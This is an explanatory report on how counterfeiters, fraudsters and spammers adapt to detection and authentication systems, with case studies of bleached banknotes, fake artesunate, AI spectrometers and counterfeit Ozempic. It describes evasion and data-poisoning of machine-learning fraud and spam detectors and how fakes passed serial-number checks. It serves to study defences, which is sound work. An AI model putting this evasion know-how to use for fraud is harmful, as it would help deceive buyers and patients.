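# How counterfeiters, fraudsters and spammers adapt to AI detection and authentication systems

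## What detectors and authentication systems check, and how attackers learn to pass

Banks, medicine regulators, email providers and online platforms run systems that try to tell genuine payments, tablets, messages, faces and photographs from fakes. Some are detectors, which score each item and flag it when the score passes a set level. Others perform authentication, which uses a feature, a record or a secret to check that an item is genuine or that a person is who they claim to be. Both must work against what researchers call an adaptive adversary, an attacker who changes method in response to the defence.

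Many American shops test banknotes with a detection pen, which holds an iodine solution. Corbin's *Counterfeit Corner* explains that iodine turns dark on starch, which ordinary copy paper contains and banknote paper does not, so the pen leaves a black mark on a $100 note printed on copy paper. In March 2022 a federal judge sentenced a New Jersey man to five years in prison for a scheme that got past the pen by bleaching genuine $1 notes and printing the image of a $100 note on them, as the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of Virginia reported in *Man Sentenced to Prison for Leading Counterfeiting Conspiracy* (2022). The Secret Service had traced over $235,000 in similar notes across the country since 2019, though other people may have made some of them. According to court documents cited in the Miami Herald's *Man used bleach, $1 bills and a little creativity*, the group used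 real paper because it would feel right and pass the pen test, and picked shops that had no scanner. Two men in Indiana used the same approach in early 2025, making at least 30 fake $100 notes from genuine $10 notes, according to *Funny Money, Real Consequences* from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Indiana.

Shops use counterfeit detection pens to check whether a note is genuine, but the pens only detect starch in the paper. This worked until counterfeiters printed on real banknote paper. Genuine notes can also fail the test, and Clay (2012) studied both kinds of error in *Limitations of the Counterfeit Detection Pen On United States Currency*. The Federal Reserve, in *How do I determine if a banknote is genuine?*, tells people to rely on the watermark and the security thread instead.

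### Three kinds of check

A watermark is hard to copy. The European Union Intellectual Property Office's *Anti-counterfeiting and anti-piracy technology guide* attributes the security of such marks to the material itself, such as the chemistry of an ink, and to the difficulty of reproducing the information in a printed pattern. Checking them is cheap and often requires only the naked eye or a smartphone. But a forger only has to pass the inspection that people actually carry out, which may be much less strict than the designer intended.

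Other systems give each item an identity that a checker can look up. The EUIPO guide describes electronic tags that either carry product information themselves or give access to a database that holds it. A lookup alone confirms that a record exists for the number on the box, but not that the box is the one the manufacturer created the record for, so a fake with a copied number can pass unless somebody notices the same number in two places. Some marks combine a lookup with a check of the mark itself. According to the EUIPO guide, the producer records each mark's signature on the production line, and a checker can later compare the mark on the product with that record.

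Neither approach helps much with an email from a stranger or a payment made with somebody else's card details, because the details may be valid. Here organisations use a score learned from past cases. *Displacing big data*, by Hutchings, Pastrana and Clayton, describes the usual procedure: a company collects data on its customers' behaviour, picks out the known crimes, works out how the criminals' behaviour differed, and flags new behaviour that resembles theirs. For a card payment, the evidence might include the buyer's location, browser, language setting and spending pattern, so an attacker has no single feature to forge. But the score can also flag honest people whose behaviour resembles that of past criminals.

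### Error rates and the base rate

The level at which a detector raises an alarm is its threshold. Four further terms describe how well it does:

- Sensitivity is the share of bad items that the detector flags.
- The false positive rate is the share of good items that it wrongly flags.
- Specificity is one minus the false positive rate.
- The base rate is the share of bad items among everything checked.

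An operator can nearly always catch more fakes by lowering the detection threshold, but this also flags more genuine items. The operator cannot choose the base rate, the share of all items checked that are fake, and it greatly affects how likely a flagged item is to be fake.

Take a million items, of which 100 are fake. A detector with 95% sensitivity flags 95 of the fakes. If its false positive rate is 0.1%, which sounds very good, it also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 genuine items. That makes roughly 1,095 alarms, and about 9% of them are right. In general, with base rate b, sensitivity s and false positive rate f, the share of alarms that are right is

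b × s / (b × s + (1 − b) × f).

Since b is tiny here, the second term in the denominator swamps the first unless f is tiny as well. Keeping the same 100 fakes in a million and the same sensitivity, and changing only the false positive rate, gives this:

| False positive rate | False alarms | True alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 10,000 | 95 | about 1% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 95 | about 9% |
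| 0.01% | about 100 | 95 | about 49% |
| 0.001% | about 10 | 95 | about 90% |

Perfect sensitivity, by comparison, would barely move the 9%.

Security researchers have long known that when attacks are rare, even a low false positive rate can make most alarms false. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small computer installation that produced a million log records a day and had two break-ins a day, each touching about ten records. Even if the system caught every intrusion, a false positive rate of one in 100,000 would leave about a third of the alarms false. At one in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be real, and Axelsson expected the person on duty to stop caring well before the rate got that high. He also cited security lore that the time to get round an electronic alarm is during normal daytime operation,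 when staff are likely to be lax because they are used to false alarms. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that most detectors of unusual network activity still had false positive rates of around one in 100, with rare exceptions at one in 1,000.

Collecting more data about each item does not always solve the problem. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) points out that the more attributes a screening system compares, the more innocent people match several of them by chance, and that in a population of millions even very rare coincidences become close to certain.

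A detector can still be useful when only 9% of its alarms are correct. This one has cut a million items down to about 1,100 and raised the concentration of fakes from one in 10,000 to about one in 12. That may be enough if the next step is a quick text message to the cardholder, but not if it is freezing someone's account. If attackers learn to pass and sensitivity falls from 95% to 50%, the detector still raises the same thousand false alarms, so the share of alarms that are correct drops to about 5%.

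### Evasion, poisoning and displacement

Evasion means changing an item so that a detector already in use passes it. The bleached note is one example, and Hutchings and her colleagues describe a longer exchange in the trade in fraudulent airline tickets. Fraudsters booked shortly before departure, so that the flight would leave before anyone confirmed the fraud, and they booked each leg separately as a one-way trip. After one-way bookings became a warning sign, fraudulent bookings often included a return flight that nobody meant to take. The extra leg cost the traveller nothing because the card belonged to someone else.

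Poisoning works earlier, on the data a detector learns from. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025) likewise places poisoning at the training stage and evasion at the stage when the system is in use. In email, for example, providers train their filters on users' reports of what is spam, so spammers submitted false votes about their own messages. According to Hutchings and colleagues, providers then added a second learning system to find the false votes and discard them before they reached the first. Poisoning is harder in card payments. In *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection*, Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023) judge that even many fraudsters working together would struggle to inject enough transactions to shift a model that learns from a payment system's enormous daily volume. They add that a system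 that retrains often may give the newest data disproportionate weight, in which case fewer false examples might be enough.

Displacement is when offenders switch to another target, method or channel after a defence improves. Choosing shops without scanners was one example. Another came when merchants got better at spotting stolen cards, and ticket fraudsters instead took over loyalty-point accounts, tricked travel agencies into giving up their booking logins, and broke into business accounts. Some advised one another to buy from small agencies that could not afford fraud detection. Displacement makes a defence hard to judge from its own figures, because fraud can fall at the shop that installed it and rise at the one next door. The defence may still have helped if the new method costs offenders more or earns them less, but somebody has to measure that separately.

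Test results can overstate how well a detector will work in service. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) describes a common mistake in malware research, where testers mix old and new samples, so that the detector is in effect trained on data from the future and scores better than it could in service. Splitting the data by date fixes this, but last year's fakes were still made to beat last year's defence. A high score on them is weak evidence that the detector will catch what the same people make once it is running. The risk is greater when a detector relies on something incidental. If most recorded attacks came from one range of network addresses, a model may learn mainly to recognise that range, and an attacker can then evade it by connecting from somewhere else.

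Detectors also become less accurate when nobody is trying to beat them. Customers travel, change jobs and buy new phones, so a model of normal spending goes out of date. This is called concept drift. Retraining on recent data usually fixes it, because customers do not change their habits to confuse the bank. Hutchings and her colleagues compare this to the weather: "Thunderclouds do not cheat". Attackers, however, shift towards whatever the current model lets through, and retraining gives them a reason to shift again. Drift and deliberate evasion can look alike in monitoring figures for a while, because both slowly reduce accuracy. Tools that watch for drift do not settle which one is happening. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) showed in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* that attackers can target the drift detector as well as the malware classifier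 it supports.

### Five questions that decide how the contest goes

Some defences hold for years, while others fail within weeks. The difference depends largely on what the attacker learns from each attempt, how much an attempt costs, whether the defence relies on a secret, how soon the defender learns whether its judgments were correct, and who bears the loss.

Attacker feedback is what an attacker learns from seeing whether an attempt is passed or blocked. If the feedback is immediate and repeatable, the attacker can keep adjusting until something works. Designers of intrusion detectors have tried to prevent this by choosing the detection rule at random, but an attacker who can interact with the system for long enough may still infer the pattern. Delaying the feedback makes it harder for the attacker to learn what works. In card fraud, a human investigator may review a payment after the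 system has accepted it and then block the card, so, as Lunghi and colleagues observe, the fraudster can't conclude from an accepted payment that the method is safe.

Each trial uses up one of the fraudster's stolen cards. Someone with an unlimited supply could use each card once and quickly learn how the model behaves. The researchers leave open how many cards would make this a realistic threat. Spammers, by contrast, can afford many failures because sending another message costs almost nothing.

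A detection rule is harder to keep secret than a cryptographic key. A key can stay secret while its owner uses it every day, and the owner can replace it after a leak. A rule about what looks suspicious tends to leak through use, because each blocked attempt gives attackers a hint. People also sell such rules, and posts on a market for stolen data suggested getting them by taking a job at a firm that makes fraud detection systems or finding an unscrupulous employee there. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* therefore recommends testing, where possible, against an attacker who knows the whole system. A bank keeps an advantage even if its rules leak, because it has years of a customer's purchases on file and a thief trying to imitate that customer usually does not.

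To learn from past attacks, defenders need to find out reliably which items were in fact bad, which researchers call ground truth. Email users supply it within hours by reporting spam. With malware it comes slowly and with errors. Services that pool the verdicts of many antivirus products are not always consistent, and one recommended remedy is to wait until a sample's label stops changing. While defenders wait, the attackers' current method keeps working. The fraudsters who booked last-minute flights exploited this delay.

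The incentive to check for fraud also depends on who bears the loss. When a fraudster uses stolen card details online, the merchant generally bears it, but the bank that issued the card is the one able to confirm the fraud. Hutchings and her colleagues found that these banks often gave enquiries about such fraud low priority. With cash, the Federal Reserve warns that whoever ends up holding a fake note loses the money. This gives a shop a reason to check notes, but it also gives anyone who finds a fake in the till a reason to keep quiet about it. Even a company that bears the whole loss may let some fraud through if a stricter rule would turn away so many honest customers that it would make less money.

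### Limits of the evidence

Fraud statistics count only detected fraud. An undetected forgery is counted as genuine, so measuring a detector's sensitivity in service requires an independent way to find what it missed, such as carefully examining a random sample. A fall in recorded fraud may mean that there is less fraud or that the fakes have improved.

The organisations with the best data have reasons not to share it. Payment companies keep their results confidential, which Lunghi and colleagues call a significant obstacle to research. Vendors do publish figures, but they choose which ones. Hutchings and her colleagues cite one such figure, on the daily volume of new malware, with a note reminding readers to treat commercial statistics critically.

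Laboratory methods of attack are public, but it is unclear whether criminals use them. Much of the research relies on gradients, which show how to move a model's score the most with the smallest change to an input. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that actual attackers use simple tactics. In slides on the same work, Apruzzese (2023) reported that a search of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures involving AI, found no real incident that stemmed from gradient-based methods. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed published "real-world" attacks on machine learning and found that academics had staged a number of them, without malice. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that gradient-based attacks on network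 intrusion detectors are impractical because a real attacker cannot see inside the deployed model, and the detectors were not designed to take queries from outsiders.

The best direct evidence of criminals' own methods comes from 100 phishing pages, fake sites built to steal login details, that had got past a security company's commercial detector. Two researchers tried to work out what each page's maker had done to evade it. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) reports that they found 25 pages that altered the style of the company name, 20 that used cropping, 16 that left the name out and 11 that stretched the logo. A person can make these changes in an ordinary image editor. But the researchers inferred intent from the finished pages, so a stretched logo may have been careless work rather than a deliberate trick.

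Simple methods may also be effective. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who makes random changes and keeps whichever works best, without ever computing a gradient. Defenders are left uncertain about the threat. Lunghi and colleagues point out that a bank that underestimates it stays open to the first competent attack, while one that overestimates it gives up accuracy for robustness it may not need, which leads to false alarms and missed ordinary fraud every day.

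## Fake malaria tablets: copied holograms and field tests of the tablet

Artesunate is a malaria drug developed in China and widely used in South East Asia. From 1998 counterfeiters sold copies there that contained little or no artesunate. Doctors and chemists who collected the fakes published their findings, including the spelling mistakes on the packs. In Asia the counterfeiters copied only the tablets of Guilin Pharmaceutical, a company in southern China whose blister packs carried a hologram.

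*Manslaughter by Fake Artesunate in Asia* (Newton, McGready and colleagues, 2006) describes one of the deaths. In February 2005 a 23-year-old man with malaria came to a rural hospital in eastern Myanmar (Burma), and the staff gave him tablets with Guilin's name on them. Researchers had followed 600 patients with similarly heavy infections in that area since doctors there began using this family of drugs, and none had died. This man fell into a coma on the third night and died soon afterwards. His tablets contained paracetamol and about 10 mg of artesunate, whereas genuine ones contain about 50 mg. The hospital had bought them in good faith and then learned that its whole stock was fake. The village committee gathered all the artesunate it could find in local shops, genuine and fake, and burned it in public.

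### Sixteen kinds of fake

Newton, Fernández and colleagues (2008), in *A Collaborative Epidemiological Investigation into the Criminal Fake Artesunate Trade*, examined 391 samples of artesunate from Vietnam, Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar and the Thai–Myanmar border. They judged 195 to be counterfeit from their packaging. Laboratory tests confirmed this for all 195, none of which contained more than 12 mg of artesunate per tablet. About half of the samples were therefore fake, but this is only a rough guide to the market because much of the collecting was ad hoc.

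The earliest fakes, with labels that gave 1996 as the year of manufacture, had neither a sticker nor a hologram. Packs with a sticker imitating the hologram bore dates from 1998 onwards, and packs with an actual hologram bore dates from 2000. By May 2006 the investigators had sorted the fakes into 14 types, mainly by their sticker or hologram, and by February 2007 they had 16. Some of the stickers were rainbow-coloured foil etched with a picture. The best copies were real holograms with the words "Guilin Pharma" in microscopic letters under a drawing of a river, and with the drug's Chinese registration code, X-52, which showed up under ultraviolet light. Few buyers at a village pharmacy would have checked either detail, so their makers had evidently studied the genuine pack with some care.

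Even so, every fake hologram had misaligned blocks of colour in its outer ring. One type seemed to move when tilted up and down, whereas the genuine hologram moved when tilted from side to side. One blister pack had "Tabtle" for "Tablet". On the seven fakes whose printing investigators examined closely, the text was thick and blurred because the counterfeiters had used silk-screen printing, while Guilin used offset. Someone with a magnifying lens and a genuine pack for comparison could see most of these flaws.

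The bar code on the box did not help identify fakes. A handheld scanner read it on all seven fakes tested, because the counterfeiters had copied the number that Guilin printed on every box. Batch numbers were more useful, but only in the west of the region. Guilin told the investigators which numbers it had used, and 73% of those checked in the west (Myanmar, the Thai border and northern Laos) were invalid, compared with only 1.5% in the east (Vietnam, Cambodia and southern Laos). Most of the fakes in the west had proper holograms, while most of those in the east had poor stickers, so looking up batch numbers would have exposed many of the fakes with good holograms but almost none of those with bad stickers. Two groups of counterfeiters seem to have taken trouble over different parts of the pack.

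Guilin's packs for export to Myanmar had gold foil and a Myanmar registration number. Until 2005 no known fake had either, but in 2006 the investigators found fakes with both. This is the clearest sign in the record that the fakes were catching up with the genuine packs, although the counterfeiters may simply have copied a newer pack without knowing what inspectors were looking for.

Some of Guilin's confidential security features never appeared on the fakes. Newton and colleagues suggest that the counterfeiters found them too hard or expensive to copy, or did not know they existed. The investigators' warning sheets listed telltale features of each known fake so that health workers could recognise it. Counterfeiters could also read the sheets, but it is unknown whether any used them to correct their fakes.

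Mekophar, a Vietnamese company, added a hologram to its artesunate packs because of counterfeits. *Poor quality vital anti-malarials in Africa* (Newton, Green and colleagues, 2011) describes fakes of this brand, bought in Cameroon in 2007, with a hologram that did not look like Mekophar's. The counterfeiters seem to have expected buyers to look for a hologram without knowing what should be on it. In 2007, the Swiss company Novartis changed its malaria drug Coartem from eight tablets a blister to six. Fakes from Ghana with 2008 and 2009 dates still had eight, while fakes from Cameroon had six, so either a different group made the Cameroonian ones or the counterfeiters had followed the change. The researchers at first took one of the Ghanaian packs for genuine, but its tablet count and smudged codes showed that it was fake, and the laboratory found none of the drug in it.

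### Pollen, chalk and arrests

In May 2005 doctors, scientists and World Health Organization officials met the international police organisation INTERPOL in Manila and agreed to look for whoever was making the fakes. Better descriptions of the tablets had not revealed this, so they examined material that had got into the tablets by accident or that the counterfeiters had used as filler.

Many of the fakes contained calcite, the mineral in chalk. The proportions of its carbon and oxygen isotopes (atoms of the same element with different weights) indicated that it came from rock formed at high temperature, not ordinary limestone. This kind of calcite is mined west of Nanning, in southern China near the Vietnamese border. The tablets also contained pollen from firs, pines, willows and elms, which grow in a temperate climate, and some contained pollen from the walnut family, which suggested southern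 China. All the fakes contained specks of charcoal, and some had so many that the factory was probably in a place with badly polluted air.

None of this was conclusive. Wind carries pollen a long way, and some may have arrived with the starch rather than settling at the factory. But the laboratories worked without seeing one another's results, and the chemical, mineral and pollen evidence was consistent with the same border region. In March 2006 the head of INTERPOL presented the findings to China's Ministry of Public Security in Beijing.

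The ministry then ran its own criminal investigation. It arrested a person from Yunnan province, on the Myanmar border, who had allegedly bought 240,000 fake blister packs, and a person from Guangdong who had allegedly sold them. According to the allegations, 216,000 of the packs had already been sold at the border, and the police seized the other 24,000. Guilin exported 272,000 genuine packs to Myanmar and Thailand over roughly the same period, so fakes made up nearly half of the known trade.

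The counterfeiters had worked on what a buyer would look at and had no reason to worry about pollen. Such traces would have been hard to fake anyway. Perez-Mon, Hauk and colleagues (2025), in *Hide and seek with falsified medicines*, argue that deliberately matching a medicine's full set of isotope ratios would cost more than making the medicine legally. Pollen analysis is slow and has few specialists, but they describe faster methods, including sequencing the DNA that plants, fungi and bacteria leave in a tablet. Investigators still lack reference databases for these methods and an established public procedure for combining them. Meanwhile, good printing and packaging equipment has become cheaper for criminals.

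The last two of the 16 types are weak evidence that the counterfeiters reacted to the meeting in Beijing, although both came to light after it. One of them, type 15, was on the seized packs. Its hologram closely resembled an earlier one but lacked the ultraviolet mark, so in that respect the copy had become worse. The seizure seems to have disrupted only the western trade, and Newton and colleagues warned that a second group might still be supplying the east.

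In Laos, at least, the fakes later disappeared. *A stratified random survey of the proportion of poor quality oral artesunate* (Sengaloundeth, Green and colleagues, 2009) reports that shoppers visited 180 randomly selected outlets there in 2003. Of the 25 that sold artesunate, 22 sold fakes. *A Repeat Random Survey of the Prevalence of Falsified and Substandard Antimalarials* (Tabernero, Mayxay and colleagues, 2015) describes a second survey in 2012, limited to the south, where most of the remaining malaria was. It found no fake artesunate, and only seven of 144 outlets still sold artesunate tablets.

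Tabernero and colleagues mainly credit the collapse of the trade in tablets that contained only artesunate. Guilin stopped making them in 2008, and by then Laos was giving patients free combination drugs through public clinics, so the counterfeiters had largely lost the product they were copying. Drug regulation had also improved, and the survey cannot isolate the effect of any one change. The counterfeiters may have switched to combination drugs, since reports of fake ones were growing in Africa, and pollen in several African fakes was consistent with manufacture in eastern Asia. However, fakes of related drugs had appeared in Tanzania as early as 2001, well before the arrests, and nobody has shown that the same people were behind the African fakes.

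### A colour test and a little of the real drug

Inspectors could also test the tablet itself. The Fast Red dye test is a simple colour test for artesunate, and in the 2003 survey of Laos its results matched full laboratory analysis on all 30 samples, 27 of them fake. Four of the fakes contained artemisinin, a close chemical relative of artesunate, but still failed the test. The acid used in the test makes chalk fizz, and Guilin's tablets contained no chalk, so fizzing also indicated a fake.

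The test did so well because those 27 fakes contained no artesunate. A test that only detects whether a drug is present can pass a tablet with a fraction of the proper dose. By 2006 Newton and colleagues were warning that some fakes might pass, depending on how much of the drug they contained. Three types of fake from eastern Myanmar contained between 3.5 and 12.1 mg per tablet. Measuring the dose properly takes a laboratory method such as high-performance liquid chromatography (HPLC), which separates the ingredients of a dissolved tablet and measures each one.

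The counterfeiters may have added artesunate to beat the test, but the 2008 investigation that raised this possibility did not prove it, and some of its evidence suggests an accident. In one type of fake, the artesunate was only on the surface of the tablet, perhaps because the press still had some of the real drug in it. The counterfeiters also seem to have used whatever powders they had. Mass spectrometry, which identifies chemicals by the weight of their molecules, found paracetamol, several antibiotics and safrole, a carcinogen used to make ecstasy.

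Counterfeiters may have added other ingredients to imitate the taste and colour of malaria drugs. Chloroquine, an older malaria drug that no longer works against the most dangerous form of the disease in Asia, is bitter, and many patients there expect a malaria drug to taste bitter. The fake Coartem from Ghana contained an unidentified yellow pigment, and genuine Coartem is yellow because of one of its active ingredients. If so, counterfeiters could plausibly also try to pass a dye test, but this is a guess.

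A small dose of artesunate is too weak to cure the patient but gives an advantage to parasites that can survive the drug, so Newton and colleagues feared that such fakes would help to breed resistance. A test that detects only whether artesunate is present could therefore make matters worse, if it led counterfeiters to replace fakes containing none with fakes containing a little.

### AI spectrometers

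Handheld spectrometers are meant to do better than a dye test without the cost of a laboratory. A near-infrared spectrometer shines invisible light on a tablet and measures how much comes back at each wavelength. Software compares this spectrum with a library of spectra from genuine tablets. The spectrum depends on the fillers as well as the drug, so a counterfeiter would have to match both. Because brands can use different fillers, the library may need a separate entry for each brand.

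Maffioli and Anyakora (2025), in *A comparative study between Near-Infrared (NIR) spectrometer and High-Performance Liquid Chromatography (HPLC)*, tested one of these devices in Nigeria. Its maker, which they do not name, described it as AI-powered. Shoppers bought branded medicines from pharmacies in six cities in November 2022. The researchers scanned 1,142 samples with the device and sent 246 of them to a laboratory. A sample failed the laboratory test if its active ingredient was below 90% or above 110% of the stated amount. The device flagged 7 of the 62 samples that failed and 48 of those that passed.

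| Type of medicine | Samples | Failed in the laboratory | Caught by the device | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painkillers | 110 | 19 | 7 | 48 |
| Antibiotics | 38 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Blood-pressure drugs | 31 | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| Malaria drugs | 67 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 246 | 62 | 7 | 48 |

The device had a sensitivity of 11% and a false positive rate of 26%. It passed every sample that was not a painkiller. The samples it passed were more likely to fail in the laboratory (29%) than the samples it flagged (13%).

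The device flagged 55 of the 1,142 samples it scanned, and all 55 were among the 246 sent to the laboratory. Because flagged samples were heavily over-represented in that group, the false positive rate across everything the shoppers bought was probably well below 26%, and the sensitivity was probably even lower than 11%.

There is no sign that anyone had adapted to this device. Many of the medicines it missed were probably not fakes. Maffioli and Anyakora did not separate falsified medicines from substandard ones, which are authorised products that miss their quality standard, and a genuine tablet with 88% of its stated dose would have failed the laboratory test. *Medicine quality assessment in Nepal using semi randomised sampling* (Schreiber, Haque and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that substandard medicines are about six times as common as falsified ones in low- and middle-income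 countries. A survey of more than 10,000 malaria drug samples, described in the meeting report *Fake anti-malarials*, found fakes in two of six countries and substandard drugs in all six.

The library is one likely reason for the poor result. Only 3 of the 20 products on the shoppers' list were in it when the study began, and two of those were painkillers. The company added the rest but did not share the results of its training. The researchers concluded that the software had learned painkillers better than anything else, but it still missed 12 of the 19 painkiller failures.

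A modest shortfall in dose is also hard to detect with spectrometers in general. In Nepal, Schreiber and colleagues tested two portable Raman spectrometers, which shine a laser on the tablet and measure the scattered light. For three of the four drugs, the spectra showed the right ingredient in nearly every sample. But the spectra of good and bad tablets were often too similar to tell apart, and the differences that did appear had more to do with the colour of the tablet's surface. *An evaluation of portable screening devices to assess medicines quality* reports that spectrometers detected between 6% and 50% of samples with too little active ingredient, although their makers had not claimed that the standard software could do this. Two other devices, designed to measure the amount, detected 100% and 83%, but their specificity was only 60% and 50%.

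Results are much better when the task is narrower. Rais (2025) reports in *Rapid detection and quantification of falsified Viagra using cloud-based portable NIR technology* that a portable near-infrared device with machine learning distinguished genuine Viagra from seized fakes. It also estimated how much of the drug each fake contained, in close agreement with a laboratory method. In *Usefulness of medicine screening tools in the frame of pharmaceutical post-marketing surveillance*, Waffo Tchounga, Sacré and colleagues (2023) used a near-infrared device that cost about $1,600 on 292 samples of two antibiotics in Cameroon. It identified the active ingredient correctly every time, but they checked only whether the right drug was present, not whether there was enough of it.

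The tests used a fixed set of fakes that nobody had designed to get past the device. The Viagra fakes came from seizures. In Cameroon the researchers used seven products containing related drugs and ten dummy tablets with no drug as stand-ins for fakes. The results are good evidence that a spectrometer can catch crude fakes, but little evidence of how it would perform against a counterfeiter who owns one and can try out recipes on it. A fake with part of the proper dose, like the tablets from the hospital in Myanmar, would be a harder test.

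Keeping the library complete is difficult even without such an opponent. In *Verification of the active pharmaceutical ingredient*, Gabel (2023) found that a near-infrared model readily caught tablets with no drug or the wrong one, but recognised only 15 of 19 genuine products from outside its training set. Accuracy also fell when spectra from different units of the same device were pooled. Manufacturers could help by supplying genuine samples, but often do not. When Newton and colleagues asked 19 companies for samples of their malaria drugs, six replied. In the 2012 survey of Laos, Tabernero and colleagues had a handheld device that compares packs and tablets with genuine ones under several kinds of light, but they lacked a genuine product for about two thirds of the medicines. Of the 23 samples they could check, 13 looked different from the genuine product, but 12 of those contained the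 right amount of the drug.

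## Counterfeit Ozempic and the checking of serial numbers

The bar code on Guilin's boxes did not help against fakes, because every box had the same one and the counterfeiters copied it. Since February 2019, European Union rules have required makers of prescription medicines to put a unique number on each pack, and pharmacies to look it up when they dispense the pack. Counterfeiters can copy these numbers too, and some did so on packs of Ozempic, a diabetes injection from the Danish company Novo Nordisk that many people also take to lose weight.

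### How the check works

The European Commission's *Trends in the falsification of medicinal products* (2024) describes the European Medicines Verification System. The manufacturer gives each pack a serial number, prints it on the box in a two-dimensional bar code, and uploads it to a European hub that connects the national databases. The number is then active. When a pharmacist dispenses the pack, they scan the code, and the software checks that the number is on record and active. If it is, the pharmacist can hand over the pack, and the database marks the number as used. Any later scan of that number raises an alert. Each box also has a seal or similar device that shows whether anyone has opened it.

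Wholesalers check far fewer packs. They need not scan those that come from the maker or from a wholesaler that the maker has designated.

An invented serial number fails the check because the database has no record of it. A copied number is harder to catch because it matches a real record, and only that record's status can reveal the copy. If a pharmacy has already scanned and dispensed the real pack, the copy raises an alert. If the real pack is still on a shelf, the copy passes, and the alert comes later, when a pharmacist scans the real one and a patient may already have the fake. If a pharmacist sells the real pack without scanning it, its number stays active, and a copy can pass until the number expires or someone uses it.

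### The European fakes of 2023

In October 2023 regulators were investigating fake Ozempic pens with German labels found at wholesalers in the EU and the UK. According to the European Medicines Agency (EMA), the pens came from wholesalers in Austria and Germany and had batch numbers, bar codes and serial numbers from genuine packs. When the packs were scanned, the serial numbers showed as inactive, which alerted the businesses handling them.

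EMA did not explain why the numbers were inactive. Most likely someone had already checked the genuine packs out of the system. If the counterfeiters had copied numbers from packs still waiting for sale, the first scan of each number would have raised no alert. The database flagged these fakes partly because the counterfeiters had used inactive numbers, either by choice or because they could get no others.

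MHRA's *Falsified Ozempic (semaglutide) pens identified at two wholesalers in the UK* (2023), from the British medicines regulator, describes fake pens that differed substantially from real ones but came in packaging that appeared authentic. Two British wholesalers had bought them from legitimate suppliers in Austria and Germany before a scan stopped the fakes. The regulator accounted for all the pens in the UK, and none had reached patients there. EMA found no evidence that legal pharmacies anywhere had dispensed the fakes. But the German and Austrian authorities found that the wholesalers in their countries had not followed required procedures, including security measures.

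### Three cases in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2025) has described three cases of counterfeit Ozempic in a single notice, which it updated as each case became known.

In December 2023 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had seized thousands of units of counterfeit Ozempic, told people to reject products with lot (batch) number NAR0074 and serial number 430834149057. A serial number should belong to only one pack, so anyone who compared two of these fakes could have seen that something was wrong. The World Health Organization (WHO) reported that this combination of lot and serial number did not match the manufacturer's records, so looking up a single pack should also have revealed the problem. The needles were fake too, so the FDA could not confirm that they were sterile.

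In April 2025 the FDA seized several hundred more counterfeit units. Their lot number, PAR0362, was genuine, so checking it alone would not have exposed any of them, but their serial numbers began with eight digits, 51746517, that marked them as fake. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid told customers in a notice, *2025-080-2 Novo Nordisk*, that a pack was counterfeit only if it had both that lot number and those eight digits.

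The December 2025 case involved dozens of units, again with a genuine lot number, PAR1229. This time FDA listed no serial numbers to avoid and told people to check the pen's label instead. The fakes had the text "EXP/LOT" to the left of the expiry date and lot number, while genuine pens had it above them. FDA did not say whether the serial numbers were genuine, so it is unclear whether looking them up would have caught the fakes. A counterfeiter who reads the notice can correct the position of the text in the next print run.

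There is no evidence that the same people were behind the three cases, although together they look like one counterfeiter learning to copy more of the pack. The fall from thousands of units to dozens also doesn't show that the trade was shrinking, because these are only the units that the FDA found.

On 29 September 2026, FDA (2026) announced charges against two men who allegedly obtained fake Ozempic from China between July 2023 and April 2024 and sold it to American distributors at deep discounts. According to the indictment, they and their associates kept selling after FDA's seizure and warning in December 2023. If so, publishing the details of one set of fakes did not stop their sales.

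### What American pharmacies had to check

Under America's Drug Supply Chain Security Act of 2013, pharmacies have had to buy only from authorised suppliers since January 2015. Since November 2020 they may generally trade only in packs that have a product identifier, which includes the serial number, lot number and expiry date. When pharmacies have reason to suspect a product, they must check the identifiers on at least three packs or 10% of the suspect packs, whichever is greater, but the law does not require them to look up every pack they dispense.

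The American definition of verification is also narrower than the European one. Under the definition quoted in FDA guidance, verifying a pack means determining whether its identifier corresponds to the one the manufacturer assigned. The European fakes of 2023 could have passed this check, because a number copied from a genuine pack does correspond and the definition does not cover whether someone has already used it.

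The FDA repeatedly postponed even the duty to check the identifiers of suspect packs. The table shows the status of this duty at the time of each case and now. A small pharmacy is one whose owner employs no more than 25 full-time pharmacists and pharmacy technicians.

| Date | Larger pharmacies | Small pharmacies |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Required, but not enforced | Required, but not enforced |
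| April 2025 | Exempt if they had begun setting up data connections with suppliers | Exempt |
| December 2025 | Required since 27 November | Exempt |
| December 2026 | Required | Exempt until 27 November 2027 |

FDA's *Wholesale Distributor Verification Requirement for Saleable Returned Drug Product and Dispenser Verification* (2023) set the policy in force in December 2023, citing pharmacies' need for more time to develop the technology. FDA's *DSCSA Exemptions from Section 582(g)(1)* (2024) then gave larger pharmacies another year. By then many companies had connected their systems, but they reported missing and incorrect data and said that fixing it could delay deliveries, including those of medicines in shortage. Novo Nordisk told FDA about the third set of fakes on 18 November 2025, nine days before the larger pharmacies' exemption ended.

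Since then, larger pharmacies and their suppliers have also had to exchange electronic records that identify each pack. A counterfeiter selling to one of these pharmacies therefore needs a plausible record as well as a plausible box. FDA's *Exemptions under the Drug Supply Chain Security Act* explains that small pharmacies got their latest extension in 2026 so that the agency could finish assessing whether they can comply.

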